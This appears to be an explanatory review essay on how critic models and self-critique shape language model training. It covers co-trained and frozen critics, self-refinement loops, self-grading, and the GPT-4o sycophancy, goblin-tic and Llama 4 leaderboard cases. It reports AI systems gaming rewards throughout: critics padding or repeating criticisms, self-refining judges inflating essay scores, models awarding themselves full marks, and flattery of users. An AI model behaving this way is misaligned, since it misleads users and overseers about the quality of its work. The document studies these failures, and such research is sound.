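On a writing benchmark, the generator's score rose from 72.3 to 76.7. It reached 76.0 with a critic that was trained and then kept fixed, and 75.4 with an untrained critic 15 times larger. The content of the comments mattered. Before the generator was trained, a comment written for the draft being revised improved the revision by 2.8 points, compared with 0.6 for a comment written for a different draft.

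Three annotators compared results for 50 prompts and preferred the text produced with the adapting critic to that produced with the fixed one by 36 to 5, with 8 ties. This makes it somewhat less likely that the gains merely reflect biases in a language model's scoring. Kim and colleagues didn't measure emphasis, flattery or other mannerisms.

Stale feedback can be harmful as well as less useful. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments, with a critic that commented on each attempt. The agents' typical mistakes changed during training. On the science tasks, a smaller Qwen model scored 82.9 with a critic that adapted, 79.1 with no critic and 68.6 with a frozen critic. Freezing the critic lowered results in all four environments. Li and colleagues caution that the agent and critic depend on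 the same outside reward, so a biased reward would mislead both.

### When critics exploit their own reward

A critic that writes comments is also a generator, so it too can overoptimize for whatever scores its output, even when it has no opponent to defeat. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models trained to compare two answers, explain their faults and choose the better one.

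Rewarding only the choice was not enough, because a model choosing between two options can be right for a bad reason. Even strong models gave flawed explanations for roughly 20–30% of their correct choices. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for making the same criticisms as a human reviewer. They first measured this by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. This led the model to produce too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

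For example, suppose the human made three points. A careful critic that makes four points and matches two of the human's has a recall of 2/3, while a critic that makes thirty points and matches all three has a recall of 1, even though its other 27 points are padding.

Wang and colleagues then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's:

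F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The careful critic now scores 0.57 and the padded one 0.18. But long training runs exposed another weakness in the scoring. The model began to repeat identical criticisms, and the rewards for its explanations rose while its choices between answers became less accurate. Repetition could raise the score if the scoring model counted each copy as a separate match. For example, if the careful critic repeated one matching point ten more times, 12 of its 14 points would match, and its F1 would rise to 0.75 without any new content. Wang and colleagues then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

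The padded critiques resemble the overlong ones in debate training but have a different cause. The debate critic wrote more because length persuaded the judge, while this critic wrote more because the formula counted matches but not misses. Removing the contest between generator and critic would not have prevented the padding.

### Which features restrain exaggeration

A critic that adapts mainly restrains the generator, by preventing it from settling into a habit that a fixed critic overlooks. The experiments on biographies, programming and agents all support this. In preliminary debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues also found that frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, though they give few details. However, they also cite an experiment with best-of-n selection in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. That experiment covered only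 ten programming problems, and selection among drafts is much weaker than training.

The critic learned to bluff and nitpick by adapting to the judge, so adaptation does not restrain it. Outside verification restrains it best, because a false objection then earns no reward, however forcefully the critic makes it. This works only where a reliable check, such as a test case or a reference text, can show whether the objection is true. It would be hard to apply to a complaint that an essay is dull.

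Word limits on the critic are easier to apply. They stopped the critic from winning by writing more and preserved the generator's accuracy, but a critic limited to 100 words can still include a false quotation. For tasks without an outside check, the evidence favours a co-trained critic with a strict word limit and a judge that can check what it reads. Developers who use one set of weights for both roles would also need to test the finished model for behaviour it learned as the critic.

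## Experiments in which a model criticises itself

When a model criticises its own work, it is both generator and critic, and the two roles have no opposing incentives. In debate training, one set of weights can also play both roles, but they receive opposite rewards. Self-criticism needs no second model or human raters, and developers use it both to improve individual answers and to produce training data. The danger is that a model may approve its own mistakes.

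### Rewriting a draft

Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the standard design for self-refinement. The model gives feedback on its own output, rewrites the output using that feedback, and can repeat the cycle as many times as the user likes.

Refinement seems to improve style more than substance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, describes an experiment on literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. It also made the translations more like the refining model's own writing.

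The goal of the rewriting matters too. When researchers had a model repeatedly revise tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers, the tweets also became more toxic. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) cite this result as a side effect of refinement. Their own experiment tested whether refinement can fail at its main goal.

### Essays whose scores rose faster than their quality

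Pan and colleagues used 23 personal essays from students' college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, human graders with a humanities background scored every version using the same criteria. Three people graded each version, and no grader saw two versions from the same series.

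With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores were still improving towards the end. This reward hacking happened within a conversation, without any training.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score the essays one at a time, without the conversation in its context. These scores stayed close to the human graders', so the inflation came largely from the conversation and not simply from how GPT-3.5 scores essays in general.

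To test how the conversation history affected the scores, the researchers let the author and the judge each see either one or three previous rounds. The judge overrated the essays when both roles saw the same rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The amount of text alone can't explain this, because one role still saw three rounds, and the judge had overrated the essays even when both roles saw only one.

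Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. They also suggest that the two roles exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but this explanation fits the results less well, since the copy without the history was also the same model. With only 23 essays, a real gap could fail to reach statistical significance. Even so, giving the critic a fresh conversation for each draft is an easy precaution.

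### Abstracts that stopped changing

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, ran a longer loop with GPT-5.5, which is several generations newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model revised 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference ten times each. The researchers measured how much each revision changed the text by edit distance, the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the next. They divided this number by the length of the longer version.

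They counted an abstract as settled once two revisions in a row changed less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. Every abstract settled. The researchers ran the loop both at the model's default level of randomness and at the lowest one:

| Measure | Default randomness | Lowest randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of revisions before settling | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Abstracts that at least one revision left completely unchanged | 94% | 100% |
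| Abstracts that the tenth revision left unchanged | 56% | 92% |

At the default setting, the average change in revision t, counting from zero, followed this curve:

change ≈ 0.0585 · exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first revision changed 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%, and the changes levelled off at 0.7%. The remaining edits were mostly to punctuation, hyphens and phrasing. Edits to a further 15 abstracts from 2020, written before assistants like these existed, levelled off in much the same way.

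These results are compatible with the essay experiment. GPT-5.5 is a more capable model, and an abstract leaves less room for embellishment than a personal essay marked on vividness and voice. Wu and colleagues also told the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing, which encourages it to stop revising. Their loop had no judge giving scores, so the model wasn't revising to raise a score.

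The two experiments also measured different things. Wu and colleagues tracked how much the text changed, while Pan and colleagues tracked whether the judge's ratings of it matched people's. Text that has stopped changing can still get higher ratings from the judge than from people.

There is little evidence that the settled abstracts were better, and none of it comes from human graders. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and preferred the last one every time. Its average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 after one revision and to 5.0, the maximum, after ten. The second increase is surprisingly large, given how little the text usually changed after the first revision.

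A loop can also settle on a wrong answer. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google improve their own answers over ten rounds. The average edit shrank by 55% between the early and late rounds, yet accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed level or fell slightly. In a second version, the models received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact, and their edits then grew by 28%. Chen and colleagues treat this as the difference between a loop that improves and one that repeats itself, but the 28% measures only how much the text changed, not whether it got better.

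### Keeping whatever scores higher

Some self-improvement loops save their results without changing the model's weights. A model proposes a change to its own instructions or program, tests the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Later sessions start from the saved version.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that test scores can easily overstate the progress made in a self-improvement loop. With a reused set of 16 test tasks, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its real performance. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points above.

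The size of the effect is about what chance would produce. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 50% proposes eight changes, none of which makes any difference. With 16 tasks, luck typically moves each measured score up or down by 12.5 percentage points, and the best of eight independent scores would be about 18 points too high on average. With 256 tasks, those figures fall to 3 and 4 points. A developer who judges progress from the loop's own log will therefore mistake this noise for improvement.

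### A preference for its own writing

A model that judges text may favour text it wrote. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias and looks at reducing it through the style of the responses and the data used in later training. The bias is hard to measure because a model's own answer is sometimes the better one. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore uses verdicts from models that wrote neither answer to separate justified from unjustified preferences. It also cites earlier evidence that models can recognise their own output, that better recognition goes with a stronger bias, and that fine-tuning can increase both. According to research cited in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), self-refinement makes text more fluent but strengthens the bias.

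This bias does less harm when a loop compares only the model's own drafts. If the model adds half a point to each draft, the ranking doesn't change. The bonus matters when the loop compares those drafts with text by people or other models, or when the most typical drafts get the largest bonus.

Some methods build in that second kind of preference by scoring a draft according to how probable the model itself finds it. The effect follows from the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty. If the score is c · log π_ref(x), where c is a positive constant, then

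π_best(x) = π_ref(x)^(1 + c/β) / Z

Suppose c equals β, so the exponent is 2, and each answer is classed as either emphatic or plain. A model that was emphatic 5% of the time becomes emphatic 0.3% of the time. One that was emphatic 60% of the time rises to 69%, and then to 84% if the process is repeated from the new model. This kind of internal critic suppresses rare behaviour, including exaggeration when it is rare, but reinforces whatever the model already does most of the time.

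### Training on answers the model has revised

Developers can also train a model on its own revised answers, so that self-criticism has a lasting effect on the model's weights. Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an influential early example. The model criticised and revised its answers according to a list of principles, and was then trained on the revised answers.

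What this does to a fault that the model already has depends on the fault, as Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found. They first trained open models to misbehave in specific ways. To produce sycophancy, for instance, they used mathematics problems in which users proposed correct answers and the model confirmed them. They then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

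Next, the models produced new training data in one of several ways. In the self-refinement version, a model drafted an answer, was told to review and improve it, and trained on the result. Sycophancy rose by 7.8 percentage points, but reward hacking fell by roughly 10.

Africa and Mani think the difference comes from how uniform each behaviour is. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while attempts at reward hacking varied widely. A habit that appears in nearly every draft is likely to survive a review by the same model. This resembles the effect of the formula above. One of their methods, which trained on the most probable of three drafts, came close to applying that formula directly, and it reduced sycophancy in only 15% of runs.

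However, the critic may not have caused most of the fall in reward hacking or the rise in sycophancy. When models trained on their own answers without any review or selection, reward hacking still fell by about 7 points, which means much of the improvement came from the extra training itself. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points under this plain self-training, which suggests that the review contributed to the increase. But Africa and Mani report a statistically significant difference in sycophancy from plain self-training for only one method, a different one that kept answers that agreed across several formats.

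Sycophancy also increased when a separate reward model chose among the drafts, so the effect was not specific to self-criticism. The increase depended heavily on the model's earlier training. Averaged over the methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but barely changed (−0.2 points) in versions that developers had already trained as assistants. The finding is most relevant to developers who apply self-training early, before a model has learned to disagree with users.

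### When the model's own grade is the reward

A stronger form of self-criticism lets the model's grade for its own work serve as the reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short proof that this rewards inflated grades over good work. ("Wireheading" means tampering with the measurement of reward, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.)

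Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. A model that always awards itself full marks earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Now suppose that an honest grade for its work can be at most r, which is below 1 because the work is imperfect. If the model grades honestly once and then does as well as possible, it earns at most

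r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total exceeds the second by at least 1 − r, which is always positive, so full marks give a higher total at every step, whatever the quality of the work. The proof shows which strategy is best, but not that training will lead to it.

To test that, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on sentiment classification, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They compared three arrangements:

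| Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Grade minus measured quality, on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Its own grade | 0.92 |
| Yes | An outside measure | 0.55 |
| No | An outside measure | No grade |

The first two arrangements used the same grading prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the grade as the reward. When the grade was the reward, Llama soon gave its summaries nearly full marks, while their measured quality settled at about 0.05. A reward that doesn't depend on the summary doesn't train the model to write a good one. With an outside measure and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20.

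Part of the severe overconfidence suggested by the 0.55 figure probably comes from the scale. The outside measure was ROUGE, which counts how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Good summaries often use different words and score far below 1, so even a fair grader could appear too generous. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is more informative, although some of it comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

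Grade inflation was much smaller on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. On sentiment, it was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade had no effect on the reward, inflation was close to zero or negative on both sentiment and arithmetic. Mistral continued to get 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

This critic failed because training rewarded it for giving high grades. A GAN's discriminator also learns throughout training, but its loss rises when it gives generated images high scores. A self-critic's reward similarly needs to be kept separate from the grades it gives.

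### Self-critique in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a more careful form of self-critique to train Kimi K2, a large open model released in 2025. For tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing, the model wrote several responses and compared them in pairs. Because the critic had to pick the better response in each pair, it could not give every response full marks.

Moonshot AI also kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and hoped that learning to recognise correct solutions would improve its judgment on other tasks. This gives the critic feedback that doesn't depend on its own judgment, although skill at checking a proof may not carry over to judging a poem.

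The critic followed written criteria, several of which targeted attention-seeking output. Responses were not supposed to open by complimenting the user or the question, or to explain why they were good. The critic was also told to mark down flattery and excessive praise. A self-critic can therefore work against exaggeration if its instructions specify what to avoid.

But Moonshot AI warned that the same criteria might make the model sound more certain than it should on ambiguous questions, because they discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong" and rewarded a single clear answer when a user asked for a recommendation. The company gave no measurement of this. The effect is plausible, since separate reward models also favour confident answers. The experiment in which a penalty for length produced overconfidence also shows how correcting one habit can encourage another.

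The next version, Kimi K2.5, extended the approach to programming, search and other work with tools. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using several alternative sets of criteria, suited to different tasks, to limit reward hacking and avoid overfitting to one set of preferences. This could reduce the pressure to sound certain, but only if some of the criteria reward appropriate doubt.

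### Which errors a model can catch

A model can often correct a slip, such as a dropped minus sign, by rereading its answer. A misconception is harder to correct because it is still there when the model checks its work. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its review fixes three-quarters of its slips and none of its misconceptions, but spoils 5% of its correct answers. If 12 of the 20 errors are slips, the review fixes 9 answers and spoils 4, raising the total to 85. If only 4 are slips, it fixes 3 and spoils 4, and the total falls to 79.

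*CritiCal* (2025) reports that self-critique helped more with mathematical reasoning than with factual questions. This may be because a model can check a calculation by redoing it, but reconsidering a date it has learned wrongly won't reveal the error. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse, but do better when they revisit explicit requirements that they can check.

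Confidence is a poor guide in such cases. Chen and colleagues describe research on self-rewarding training in which rewards tied to the model's confidence favoured the mistakes it was most sure of. Tests that a model writes for its own programs can have the same weakness. If it misreads a request for the longest number in a list as a request for the largest, the program will return the largest, the test will check for the largest, and the incorrect program will pass.

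The same division applies to attention-seeking and persuasive output. A model with clear instructions has a good chance of catching an answer that opens with a compliment, repeats itself or exceeds a word limit, because these faults are visible in the text. Whether a claim is too confident depends on whether it is true. If the model repeats its factual mistake when it criticises the answer, it will not flag the claim, and the correction has to come from a source, a test or a person outside the loop.

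## Evidence from deployed systems

Users can catch mistakes that a model overlooks in its own work. But once a company trains on their ratings, users become a critic inside the loop, and a model can learn to exploit what they like. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which the rewards used to train ChatGPT's models produced an unwanted habit. In one case a model flattered its users, and in the other several models kept mentioning goblins.

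### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It told someone who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

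OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. A base model first learns from examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets.

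The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a plain one, and the user signal scores it 0.3 higher. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, flattery changes the total reward by

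0.3w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.2

Flattery lowers the model's reward by 0.1 when w is 0.2 and raises it by 0.05 when w is 0.5. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, flattery that starts in 5% of answers would fall to 0.7% in the first case and rise to about 13% in the second. Each signal gives flattery the same score in both cases; only the weights differ.

OpenAI found that each change in the update, including those to memory and data freshness, had looked beneficial on its own, and the same arithmetic may explain why. In the example, suppose that w starts at 0.2 and that three changes each raise it by 0.1. With any one change, flattery still doesn't increase the reward, but with all three it does. Only a test that measures flattery in the combined model would reveal the problem.

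### Why the tests missed the problem

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users trying to cause direct harm.

The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. This is weak reassurance, because the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. Similarly, in the image experiments, a detector resembling the training critic showed a larger improvement than people saw.

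Expert testers, employees who talk to each new model at length before launch, gave the clearest warning. Some of them said that this model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never became a formal objection, but the second account makes the decision to launch harder to excuse.

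OpenAI launched this version of GPT‑4o because users in the test had responded well. According to four employees interviewed for the investigation, those users were also more likely to return to it every day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the withdrawal, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised, among other remedies, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and it also favoured the flattering model. A better measure would have to show whether the advice turned out well, which is much harder to find out.

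### How OpenAI withdrew the update

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights removes a disposition from the product without testing whether further training could have removed it from the updated model.

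Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The flattery began before OpenAI added the reward signal in April, so that signal can't be the whole explanation. Earlier use of the same ratings may have contributed, because OpenAI's first statement describes them as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models.

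OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several personalities. One of these, called Nerdy, was the source of the second problem.

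After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the situation calls for. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). These increases caused little alarm until a bigger one followed with GPT-5.4.

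The mentions were concentrated among users who had selected the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language and a model that enjoyed the world's strangeness, so some whimsy was to be expected. But mentions had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

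OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins during reinforcement learning with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. That percentage doesn't show how large the preference was. The outputs also differed in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playful writing in general, which happened to contain goblins. A preference for either the creatures or playful writing would be enough to make the creature words more common, as the alignment tampering experiment showed with the word "AI".

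### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the mentions it tracked during training rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

Mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the prompt and still be much rarer without it. For example, they might rise from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. For rare words, training would produce roughly this pattern if it raised the word's log-odds by the same amount regardless of the prompt. The habit passes the first test of a disposition because it appears without the prompt that accompanied the reward. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, have since produced a similar spread in small models by training them on answers to varied requests, with every answer written to include the word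 "goblin".

The words could also enter later models through their training data. OpenAI describes a second loop around the first:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain a creature word.
2. The model uses the word more often in new answers.
3. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
4. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

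From the third step onwards, the word can spread without any critic scoring it again. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. This is good evidence that the habit could outlast the feature that had encouraged it. How GPT-5.5 acquired the habit is less clear, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. The old reward, the recycled answers or both could be responsible, and OpenAI did not report training a version with only one of them.

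### What the fixes changed

OpenAI made four changes, which acted on different parts of the process:

| Fix | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | The prompt that users could select | The habit in the weights |
| Remove the reward that favoured creatures | Later reinforcement learning | Creature words in existing data |
| Filter creature words out of training data | Later fine-tuning | Related habits that a word list misses |
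| Tell GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures | The context of each conversation | The habit in the weights |

GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less when OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the Codex instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want these mentions back.

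Only the second and third changes could prevent the habit in later models, and the company's account includes no figures for a model trained after those changes. Filtering is practical here because a word list can find mentions of goblins. It would be harder for a habit like unwarranted confidence, which can be expressed in any words. Removing the reward also matters because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model can acquire a judge's trait through scores alone.

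People outside OpenAI could confirm the habit but had trouble reproducing it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before OpenAI published its explanation, quotes the operators of the Arena leaderboard. They had seen creature words increase in their own traffic without any instruction against them. The post's author spent about an hour trying to get models to mention goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. The author concluded that the habit probably did not come from RLHF. OpenAI's explanation soon contradicted this, at least if RLHF includes rewards for style.

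The tests were poorly suited to detecting the habit. According to OpenAI's explanation, the creatures appeared in metaphors, and a question about animals doesn't require a metaphor. Ten attempts are also too few to detect a rare habit reliably. If one answer in 500 mentions a goblin, there is a 98% chance that none of ten answers will.

### How much weight a post-mortem can bear

Both cases come from ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so the evidence doesn't depend on how well a language model can imitate a user. The causes of the problems are less certain. OpenAI called its diagnosis of the GPT-4o update an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. Training the same model again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two would be a proper test, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

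The goblin investigation came closer to an experiment because it followed the same training run with and without the prompt, but it did not include a run without the suspect reward. Some of the increase could therefore have another cause, though its concentration in one personality and the audit of that personality's reward make OpenAI's explanation the most likely.

OpenAI also chose what to disclose about the GPT-4o update. The newspaper investigation is a valuable check because it added two facts that the company's accounts left out: sycophancy was discussed before launch, and the restored version was also flattering. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases show why flattery can be serious, but they don't show how many of the crises would have happened with a less flattering model.

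A post-mortem also depends on someone noticing a problem. "Goblin" is a rare word, so an increase attracts attention, but few users would notice a model that said "clearly" slightly too often. The late-March version of GPT-4o remained the default for months after the company withdrew its more conspicuous successor. Companies also have little reason to write post-mortems about loops that work well. Two accounts of failure show that the problem can occur in a major product, but they don't show how common it is.

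Independent measurements could fill some of this gap, but Wu and colleagues found few that allow comparisons between the newest models. The same model name can also refer to different versions. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version under the same name, so two people who ran tests a week apart could have tested different models.

### Leaderboards as critics of whole models

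Public leaderboards also act as critics, but they rate finished models, whereas a reward model rates single answers. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, has users vote between unnamed models and uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. Developers complete the loop when they use the scores to decide which version to release or how to train the next one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several versions in private and publish only one result, which is best-of-n selection applied to models. The researchers examined data on 2 million votes and identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google.

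Selection can raise a score through luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the margins of error overlap. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning only about 52% of votes. But a developer who can publish the higher of two equivalent scores still benefits from random error.

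The two sides disagree about how large this benefit is. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but their results are inconsistent. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It added that the gain disappears as new users vote, and promised to label some scores provisional until new users have voted.

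Fresh votes remove the effect of luck on a version's score, but not the effect of voters' real preferences. The best of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. If 27 versions are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's lead of about 10 points will fade as new votes come in. If voters' real preferences vary between versions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the winner keeps a lead of about 30. LMArena regards this as a way for the leaderboard to help developers find their best model. That is true if voters' preferences match quality, but selection will just as reliably favour a version whose only advantage is a style that voters overrate. Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of one model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. The gap could reflect better quality, a style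 that voters overrate, or chance.

Developers can also train on data from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. In their experiment, raising the share of this data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the site, points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would also prefer the model trained on more of this data.

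Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because several of the critics work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. LMArena says that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept the central finding that private testing had benefited a handful of companies.

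### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard for one of its models, Maverick, which put it in second place. *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reports that the score belonged to an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", not the version people could download. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025).

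LMArena released more than 2,000 contests involving Meta's experimental version. The model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems.

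Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said he had barely been involved in the project since the first Llama.

The two versions of the model make a useful comparison because they ranked so differently, although many scores on the leaderboard were close together. The episode shows that tuning a model for conversation can win votes that the version released to the public would not. Meta did not explain how it made the experimental version, so we can't conclude that training on votes produced the long answers and emoticons.

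### Separating style from substance

LMArena had already tried to measure how much style affects its rankings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features such as length and formatting to the statistical model behind the scores:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · style difference)

Here σ is the logistic function, and γ measures how much a style feature affects votes. For length, the style difference starts from the gap in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Each model's strength is then an estimate of how it would do if both answers had the same style.

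Length had by far the largest effect. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The experimental Maverick fell only from second to fifth, so length and formatting, as this method measures them, explain a small part of its advantage over the public version.

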